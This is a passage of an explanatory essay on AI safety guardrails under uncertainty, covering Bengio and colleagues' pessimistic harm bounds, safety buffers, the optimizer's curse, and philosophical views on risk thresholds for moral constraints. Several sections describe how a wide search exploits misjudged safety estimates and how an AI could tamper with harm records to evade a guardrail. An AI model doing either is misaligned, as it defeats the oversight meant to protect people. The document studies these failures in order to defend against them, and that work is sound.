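A committee of wise people illustrates the case for pessimistic estimates. Their theories all fit the available data equally well, and one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If nine members put the risk of an action at 1% and the tenth puts it at 40%, the average is 4.9%, and the action passes a test with a 5% tolerance. But if the tenth member is right, the true risk is about eight times the average. The highest prediction on the committee can't be below the correct one, so a guardrail that uses it is safe whoever is right.

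If each member is equally likely to be right, the average of 4.9% is the calibrated probability, and the earlier Bayesian proof uses probabilities of this kind. That proof limits the violation rate averaged over the theories the agent considers possible, but Bengio and colleagues want a limit that holds under the one true theory.

#### The bound for independent data

Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail weights them. Let $P(\tau \mid D)$ be the posterior probability of theory $\tau$ given the data $D$, and let $h_\tau(x)$ be the probability of harm that $\tau$ predicts for action $x$. The guardrail finds the theory

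$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D)\, h_\tau(x)$$

and uses $h_{\tilde\tau}(x)$ as its estimate. If the observations are independent draws from the true theory $\tau^*$, and the prior gives $\tau^*$ some weight above zero, then after enough observations

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le h_{\tilde\tau}(x).$$

The proof is short. Since $\tilde\tau$ maximizes the product,

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \;\le\; \frac{P(\tilde\tau \mid D)}{P(\tau^* \mid D)}\, h_{\tilde\tau}(x).$$

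With enough independent data, the true theory becomes and remains the most probable one, and the fraction is then at most one. This happens at the same time for every action, so the bound also holds for whichever action an optimizer picks, however many it considers.

The bound can fail until there is enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough. If the true theory has a weight of 0.1 and predicts a 90% risk, while a false one has a weight of 0.9 and predicts 20%, the products of weight and risk are 0.09 and 0.18, so the guardrail will use the false theory and report a 20% risk.

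#### The bound for dependent data

An agent's choices affect what it observes next, so its data usually aren't independent, and the true theory may never become the most probable. But with probability at least $1-\delta$, its posterior weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight $P(\tau^*)$. It follows that, with the same probability,

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \;\le\; \frac{\max_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, h_\tau(x)}{\delta\, P(\tau^*)}$$

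at all times and for all actions. The denominator is often so small that the right-hand side exceeds one, in which case the bound is useless.

Bengio and colleagues get a better bound by keeping a set of credible theories. They rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory stays in this set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. The highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is then at least the true probability, at all times and for all actions.

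#### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent could pull up to 25 times per episode, but the machine exploded if a single payout exceeded a threshold. The arms with the highest average payouts were therefore also the most dangerous. They designed the test this way to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

The experiment consisted of 10,000 episodes. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near one, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The theoretical guarantee requires a very small $\alpha$. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories,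 so a 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ below about one in 20,000.

A comparison guardrail that knew the true probabilities also allowed many explosions when it tolerated a 10% risk per pull. Twenty-five pulls at that risk would end in an explosion 93% of the time.

Another of their results is related to the difference between calibration on average and calibration at the selected action. Over arms pulled at random, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires. But when $\alpha$ was large, it usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. Most of its overestimates were for less dangerous arms, where overestimating the risk was least useful.

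#### What the bounds assume

The most important assumption is that the true theory has a prior weight above zero. If all the theories considered are wrong, even the highest prediction of harm may be too low. When the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories that predict the data best, but those may still be badly wrong about harm. For dependent data, the designer must also choose $\alpha$ without knowing how much weight the prior gives the true theory.

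Both bounds require exact posterior probabilities, a countable list of theories and a definition of harm as something that either happens or doesn't. The first bound also requires that no two theories make identical predictions. A practical guardrail would have to approximate the posterior and search for the alarming theory each time the agent acts. Bengio and colleagues list these as open problems, along with limiting excessive caution.

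The approach allows for doubt about what a rule means. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that considers a range of plausible interpretations of a safety rule or moral injunction and favors the safest option when some of them imply harm. This would systematically guard the company against a lenient reading that all its lawyers share.

### A safety buffer for the company

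The appliance company can copy Wu and colleagues' upper bound by subtracting a buffer from the lawyer's estimate. If her error on plan $a$ has standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, the plan passes when

$$\hat m(a) - k\,\sigma(a) \ge 0.$$

The table shows how this affects legal plans with a true margin of +1 and illegal plans with a true margin of −1. As before, her errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar plans and 2 for unfamiliar ones.

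| Buffer (illustration) | Familiar, legal: pass | Familiar, illegal: pass | Unfamiliar, legal: pass | Unfamiliar, illegal: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0$ | 98% | 2.3% | 69% | 31% |
| $k = 1$ | 84% | 0.1% | 31% | 6.7% |
| $k = 2$ | 50% | 0.003% | 6.7% | 0.6% |

The buffer reduces violations a lot, especially among unfamiliar plans. At $k = 2$, it also rejects half of the familiar legal plans and nearly all of the unfamiliar legal plans.

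If the company considers more plans, it needs a larger buffer. At $k = 2$, a plan that is only just illegal passes 2.3% of the time, so if a hundred such plans are more profitable than any legal one that passes, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes. Keeping that risk to 5% requires a $k$ of about 3.3 for a hundred plans and 5.3 for a million. This slow growth depends on the errors being normal and independent. With heavy-tailed errors, $k$ would have to grow much faster.

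The buffer can correct the average error and still leave many violations. In the usual group of very profitable plans, the margins average −1, and the margins and errors both have a standard deviation of one. At $k = 1$, plans exactly at the threshold have a pessimistic estimate of zero, and their true margins also average zero. The company no longer overestimates these plans on average, but half of them are illegal. At $k = 2$, the company underestimates the margins of plans at the threshold by 0.5 on average, and 24% of those plans are still illegal. With this larger buffer, only 1.7% of all plans in the group pass, although 16% are legal.

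### When the uncertainty estimate is too small

The buffer depends on $\sigma(a)$, which is itself an estimate. In the earlier case, the lawyer's errors on a few plans have a standard deviation of 2 instead of the assumed 0.5. With $k = 2$, illegal plans of this kind with a margin of −1 pass 16% of the time, compared with 0.003% for plans with the same margin that she understands well. Raising $k$ to 4 cuts the 16% to 7%, but legal plans that she understands well, with a margin of +1, then pass only 2% of the time, less often than the illegal plans she misjudges.

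A search for profitable plans will tend to find those whose permissibility has been misjudged, much as it exploits errors in a prior. Yudkowsky made this objection to the hope that moral uncertainty would keep an AI safe because the AI would be unsure, and therefore careful, wherever its idea of what is good is wrong. He argued that a wide search will pick out the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

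The learning agents' uncertainty estimates can be too small. Li and colleagues name the reliability of these estimates as the main limitation of their method. Their critics learn in similar ways, so they may give similar estimates for unfamiliar actions even when all of them are wrong. In one of Wu and colleagues' navigation tasks, where costs were rare, the upper bound failed to overestimate the cost early in training. Critics that have seen hardly any costs may all predict that there are none. Li and colleagues also found early underestimation in such tasks, and concluded that it was a bigger obstacle than the way the agent explored.

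More learning doesn't always help. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers define human values by some formal property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is uncertain and takes people's protests seriously. Later it scans a brain and concludes that, by this definition, giving everyone heroin is good. The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI is no longer uncertain, so it has no reason to be cautious.

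Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer to this kind of case. They compare one theory that predicts when harm occurs with another that predicts when someone *records* harm. As long as the records are accurate, no amount of data will distinguish the two theories. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both and rejects any action that is too dangerous according to either. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it. But this only works if someone included the correct theory, and if the records become inaccurate, the evidence will start to favor the theory about records.

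Bengio, Richardson and colleagues limit their guarantee more explicitly in a later proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They describe an AI that predicts harm and withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted risk too far above the risk of saying nothing. They recommend a safety margin for errors in approximating the posterior. Their guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the truth, and it excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. It concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors by the predictor, which they argue are unlikely to arise by accident. An agent that searches for actions whose risk the predictor underestimates may need only one uncoordinated error. The guarantee also doesn't cover adversarial questions or agents built around the predictor.

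### Can an agent be cautious enough?

Yudkowsky also considered making an AI so cautious that it never underestimates how wrong it could be. He thought this might stop it from acting at all, as happened in the slot machine example when $\alpha$ was near zero. Even a less extreme version could be such a nuisance that programmers would switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe, and a wide search would then find the flaws in their definition of "seemed safe".

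One reply is that partial caution still prevents many violations, as it did for Wu and colleagues with a $k$ of only 0.5. How much it helps depends on the length of the search. Suppose the company uses a buffer of $k = 2$ but waives it for plans that look routine, and that one in twenty of the earlier example's unfamiliar, illegal plans, with a true margin of −1, wrongly looks routine.

| Probability that at least one illegal plan passes (illustration) | 10 illegal plans | 100 illegal plans |
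|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 97.5% | almost 100% |
| Buffer, waived for "routine" plans | 19% | 88% |
| Buffer for every plan | 6% | 46% |

If the company considers ten illegal plans, the exceptions triple its risk, but it is still far safer than it would be without a buffer. If it considers a hundred, the exceptions remove most of the protection, and even a buffer without exceptions fails almost half the time. Considering ten such plans and making exceptions is less risky than considering a hundred and making none.

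## What the remaining error means for a moral constraint

Suppose the appliance company has corrected for selection as well as it can. It knows how rarely plans this profitable are legal, allows for its lawyer's errors, and runs a plan only if the probability that the plan is illegal is at most 5%. One of the plans it runs turns out to be illegal anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent in this position has done wrong, because they disagree about whether right and wrong depend on the facts or on the agent's evidence.

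### Wrong on the facts and wrong on the evidence

Derek Parfit thought that "wrong" has several senses, which *not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong were the agent's beliefs true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong for someone who believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and whose beliefs were true. For example, someone who takes candy from a baby for fun, unaware that it is poisoned, does wrong in the belief-relative sense but not in the fact-relative sense.

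Selection bias affects Parfit's three senses of "wrong" differently. Suppose two companies choose among the very profitable plans from the earlier illustration, whose true margins average −1, and that a risk of breaking the law is morally acceptable only if it is at most 5%. The first company uses the correct prior for such plans and requires an estimated margin of at least 3.33. The second allows for the spread of its lawyer's errors but ignores how it found the plan, so it requires only 1.64. The table shows how often each company does wrong when it runs a plan exactly at its threshold.

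| Company (illustration) | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects for selection | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores selection | 32% | 100% | 0% |

If wrongness depends on the facts, the curse raises the rate of wrongdoing from 5% to 32%, and correcting for it only brings the rate back to 5%. If wrongness depends on the evidence, the first company does nothing wrong, even when its plan turns out to be illegal. The second does wrong every time, even in the 68% of cases where its plan is legal, because it treats the risk as 5% when its evidence supports 32%.

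Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, argues that moral obligation depends only on the evidence. He adapts a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor driving to a patient comes to a fork in the road. Route A takes 30 minutes. One of routes B and C takes 25 minutes and the other two hours, but the doctor doesn't know which. Route B is in fact the fast one, so an account based on the facts implies that the doctor ought to take it. Zimmerman thinks the doctor clearly ought to take route A, even though it is the only route the doctor knows is not the fastest.

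Zimmerman draws the same conclusion about rights. If the doctor tosses a coin, takes route B and arrives early, the doctor has still wronged the patient by gambling recklessly. By this reasoning, the company that ignores selection wrongs its customers even when its plan turns out to be legal. When the careful company's plan turns out to be illegal, its customers have lost something that was in their interest, but the company has not infringed their rights. Montague, whom Zimmerman quotes, disagrees. He holds that a woman who makes it likely that she will reveal the contents of your diary violates your rights only if she actually reveals them.

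#### What counts as the agent's evidence

On Zimmerman's view, permissibility depends heavily on which evidence is available to the agent. A company that has figures on how profitable plans fare, but has never heard of the optimizer's curse, has misread its evidence, because the figures support the higher risk whether or not anyone at the company works it out. Zimmerman accepts that people can have obligations to find things out, but he holds that neglecting them doesn't change what a person ought to do on the evidence they now have. So a company without any such figures may have done wrong by not investigating, and then acted permissibly when it ran the plan.

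An agent may also know that its estimates are inflated without knowing by how much. In *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, the philosopher Holly Smith (2011) describes a doctor, Harry, with a similar problem. His patient has a tremor, and he can do nothing or try one of two treatments. Each treatment could leave the patient without the use of a hand, while the worst result of doing nothing is losing the use of a foot. Harry can't estimate any of the probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would still do nothing.

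Smith uses Harry's case against Zimmerman, who rejected the fact-based view because a conscientious doctor would knowingly take an action that this view calls wrong. Harry likewise knowingly does what the evidence-based view calls wrong. If Zimmerman's argument worked, it would also show that Harry's obligation is to avoid the worst possible outcome, a conclusion Smith considers absurd. She does allow that avoiding the worst outcome may be the best advice for someone who knows so little. Deliberate pessimism about permissibility may likewise be good advice for an agent that can't calculate its real risk, without being what makes an action permissible.

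Evidence is a more controversial excuse for moral mistakes than for factual ones. Zimmerman's account allows for uncertainty about what is valuable as well as about the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman objects that accounts of this kind wrongly treat ignorance of basic moral principles as an excuse. If she is right, a company that corrected for selection could be excused for an unlucky error about how many customers would miss a renewal notice, but not for a mistake about whether exploiting their forgetfulness is acceptable.

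### How much risk an absolute constraint allows

The examples so far took a 5% risk as acceptable. This is hard to justify if the constraint is absolute, meaning that no benefit, however large, can outweigh it. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how people who believe in such constraints should treat an action that might violate one. (This Smith is Michael Smith.)

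Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways a moral constraint could treat risk. If it forbids every action that might violate it, it rules out almost everything, since almost anything a person does might break some forgotten promise. If it forbids only actions certain to violate it, it almost never applies, since almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to forbid actions whose risk of violating it exceeds a threshold, which is the same as the tolerated violation rate $\varepsilon$.

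One objection is that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. Tarsney asks why going to the game should be fine if there is a 27% chance that it breaks a promise, but forbidden at 28%. He nevertheless defends thresholds, arguing that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of choiceworthiness, and a better chance of reaching at least one.

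Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the man promised to help Petunia paint. In Tarsney's model, keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. The chance of an outcome worth at least 20 is then $p$ if he paints and $1-p$ if he goes to the game. Painting does at least as well at every other level, so it dominates exactly when

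$$p \ge 1 - p,$$

which means when $p$ is at least one half. Some Jesuit theologians of the seventeenth century defended a similar rule. They held that a person may act on a principle that permits an action if it is at least as probable as the principle that forbids the action. Their Jansenist opponents thought that even a small probability of wrongdoing was too much.

Even with a justified threshold, the agent must still estimate $p$, and selection distorts that estimate. In the usual illustration, where half the plans with an estimated margin of zero are illegal, Tarsney's threshold agrees with the plain permission test on all plans except very profitable ones. These need an estimated margin above 1 to bring their risk below one half.

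Other philosophers derive the threshold from what is at stake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, saving lives is worth at most 100 units, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person costs 1,000. Killing someone for certain is then never permissible, but a risk of up to 10% can be, if it saves enough lives. An agent that estimates the risk at 8% calculates an expected cost of 80 and will accept the risk for a benefit of 90. If selection has made that estimate too low and the true risk is 30%, the expected cost is 300. That exceeds the maximum benefit of 100, so no benefit could have justified the action by the agent's own standard.

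### Many small risks

Jackson and Smith's main argument against thresholds concerns several risky actions together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia tells it, two skiers on different paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. The agent believes that it ought to kill a skier who is doing this deliberately, and that killing an innocent one is absolutely forbidden. Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier, independently, has a 4% chance of being innocent. The agent may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

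$$1 - 0.96^2 = 7.8\%,$$

so the agent may not shoot both. If the theory avoids this by judging each shot separately, it allows two shots with two bullets but forbids killing both skiers with a single bullet. Neither result is plausible.

The problem gets worse with more actions. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 1% risk and independent errors, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Suppose instead that a company offers 100 discounts of the same length under one legal limit, and has chosen the length so that the risk of exceeding the limit is 1%. The discounts all share one error, so the chance of at least one violation stays at 1%, but if the length does exceed the limit, all 100 discounts are violations.

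Both agents commit one violation on average, but only the first exceeds a 5% threshold for the chance of any violation in the whole series. An agent could meet such a threshold by making all its decisions depend on one lawyer's reading of one statute. It would violate the constraint just as often on average, but all its violations would occur together.

Both calculations also assume that the agent's actions really carry a 1% risk. Jackson and Smith take the probabilities as given, but selection can make them far too low. A company that tolerates a 1% risk and ignores selection will require an estimated margin of 2.33. Among the very profitable plans at that threshold, 17% are illegal. If the company runs ten such plans with independent errors, it expects a 10% chance of breaking the law at least once, but the actual chance is 85%. Over 100 plans, it will break the law about 17 times on average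 instead of once.

#### Thresholds for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by applying it to each person separately. If a constraint rests on what each person is entitled to object to, the agent should consider the risk imposed on each person, not the chance of wronging at least one. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being an innocent victim, so the agent may shoot both, with one bullet or two.

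Huemer replies that the problem returns when several actions affect the same person. For example, if the same customers are exposed to all 100 of the company's independent 1% risks, each has a 63% chance of suffering at least one violation.

He also thinks that the individual threshold gives absurd advice. In his example, a soldier in a just war has three ways to end it, and the threshold is 10%:

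- shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant;
- bomb a building with 500 people in it, who are all innocent with probability 10% and all combatants otherwise;
- let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

The rule forbids only the first option outright, because no other option exposes anyone to a risk above 10%. The building resembles the 100 discounts, because a single mistake would make all 500 killings wrong. A threshold for each person doesn't account for how many other people the same mistake would affect. Neither does a threshold for the whole series, since it treats one violation and 500 violations alike.

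#### A stricter standard for each decision

An agent could instead keep the whole series of actions under the threshold by tightening the standard for each one. Huemer argues that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.005%. A million convictions near this limit would still punish about 50 innocent people, so the policy would be forbidden. If each juror had to count only the risks from their own past trials, two members of the same jury could need different standards of proof.

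Selection makes this approach more restrictive. To keep the risk over 100 independent decisions to 5%, the company must keep the risk in each one to about 0.05%. For the very profitable plans, even with the correct prior, it must then require an estimated margin of at least 5.64. About one such plan in 760,000 would pass, compared with one in 900 when the company accepts a 5% risk in each decision.

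Huemer concludes that constraints should have a large but finite weight. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an action with weight $W$, a violation with probability $p$ counts with weight $p \times W$. A hundred risks of 1% then weigh as much as one certain violation, whether or not the errors are independent, and two permissible risks don't become forbidden in combination. The drawback is that no constraint is absolute. The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of $p$. If selection has made the company's estimate 17 times too low, the constraint has a seventeenth of its intended weight.

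### Choosing the action most likely to be permissible

An agent that is unsure which moral view is right could choose the action most likely to be permissible, taking into account every view it finds credible. Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Because the rule maximizes a probability, Smith and Winkler's theorem applies directly if the agent's probabilities are noisy estimates.

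Suppose an agent has two possible actions and finds two moral views credible. The first view permits only the first action, and the second view permits only the second action. The agent's evidence supports a probability of 60% for the first view and 40% for the second. But the agent judges this evidence imperfectly, and the probability it assigns to the first view is equally likely to be 20 percentage points too high or too low.

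| Agent's error (illustration) | Action it chooses | Its estimate that the action is permissible | Probability its evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the first view | First | 80% | 60% |
| Favors the second view | Second | 60% | 40% |

The agent's estimate for each action is right on average, but the estimate for the action it chooses is 20 points too high every time. The probabilities of the two views must add up to 100%, so their errors are opposite, as in the worst case of the earlier two-option example. If the agent's probabilities were correct posteriors, there would be no inflation, by the earlier proof. The agent would choose the first action and correctly give it a 60% chance of being permissible.

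Lockhart's rule ignores an action's other benefits, so an agent who follows it resembles the very cautious company that always ran the plan with the highest estimated margin. As with other rankings, noise can lead to a bad choice if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the agent knows that one familiar action has an 80% chance of being permissible. It also considers ten unfamiliar actions, each with a 60% chance, but its estimate for each is equally likely to be 30 points too high or too low, independently of the others. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the ten gets an estimate of 90%. The agent will then choose that action over the familiar one, doubling its risk of doing wrong from 20% to 40%.

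The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the rule's advice depends on how the agent divides up its options. Noise makes this worse. If the agent considers only one unfamiliar action, it will overrate that action half the time. If it splits the action into ten slightly different versions and judges each one afresh, it will almost certainly overrate at least one, although the choice it faces has hardly changed.

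Another objection in the encyclopedia is that the rule ignores how serious a wrong might be. It ranks a 49% chance of committing a moral atrocity above a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong. If the estimates are noisy, the real chance of the atrocity may be well above 49%. Lockhart suggested maximizing expected rightness instead when rightness comes in degrees, which takes seriousness into account. The agent must then estimate how serious each wrong is under each moral view, on a scale that all the views share, and philosophers disagree about whether any such scale exists. Errors in these estimates can also inflate the top-ranked action's score, and no one can detect them by checking a court ruling or a simulator.
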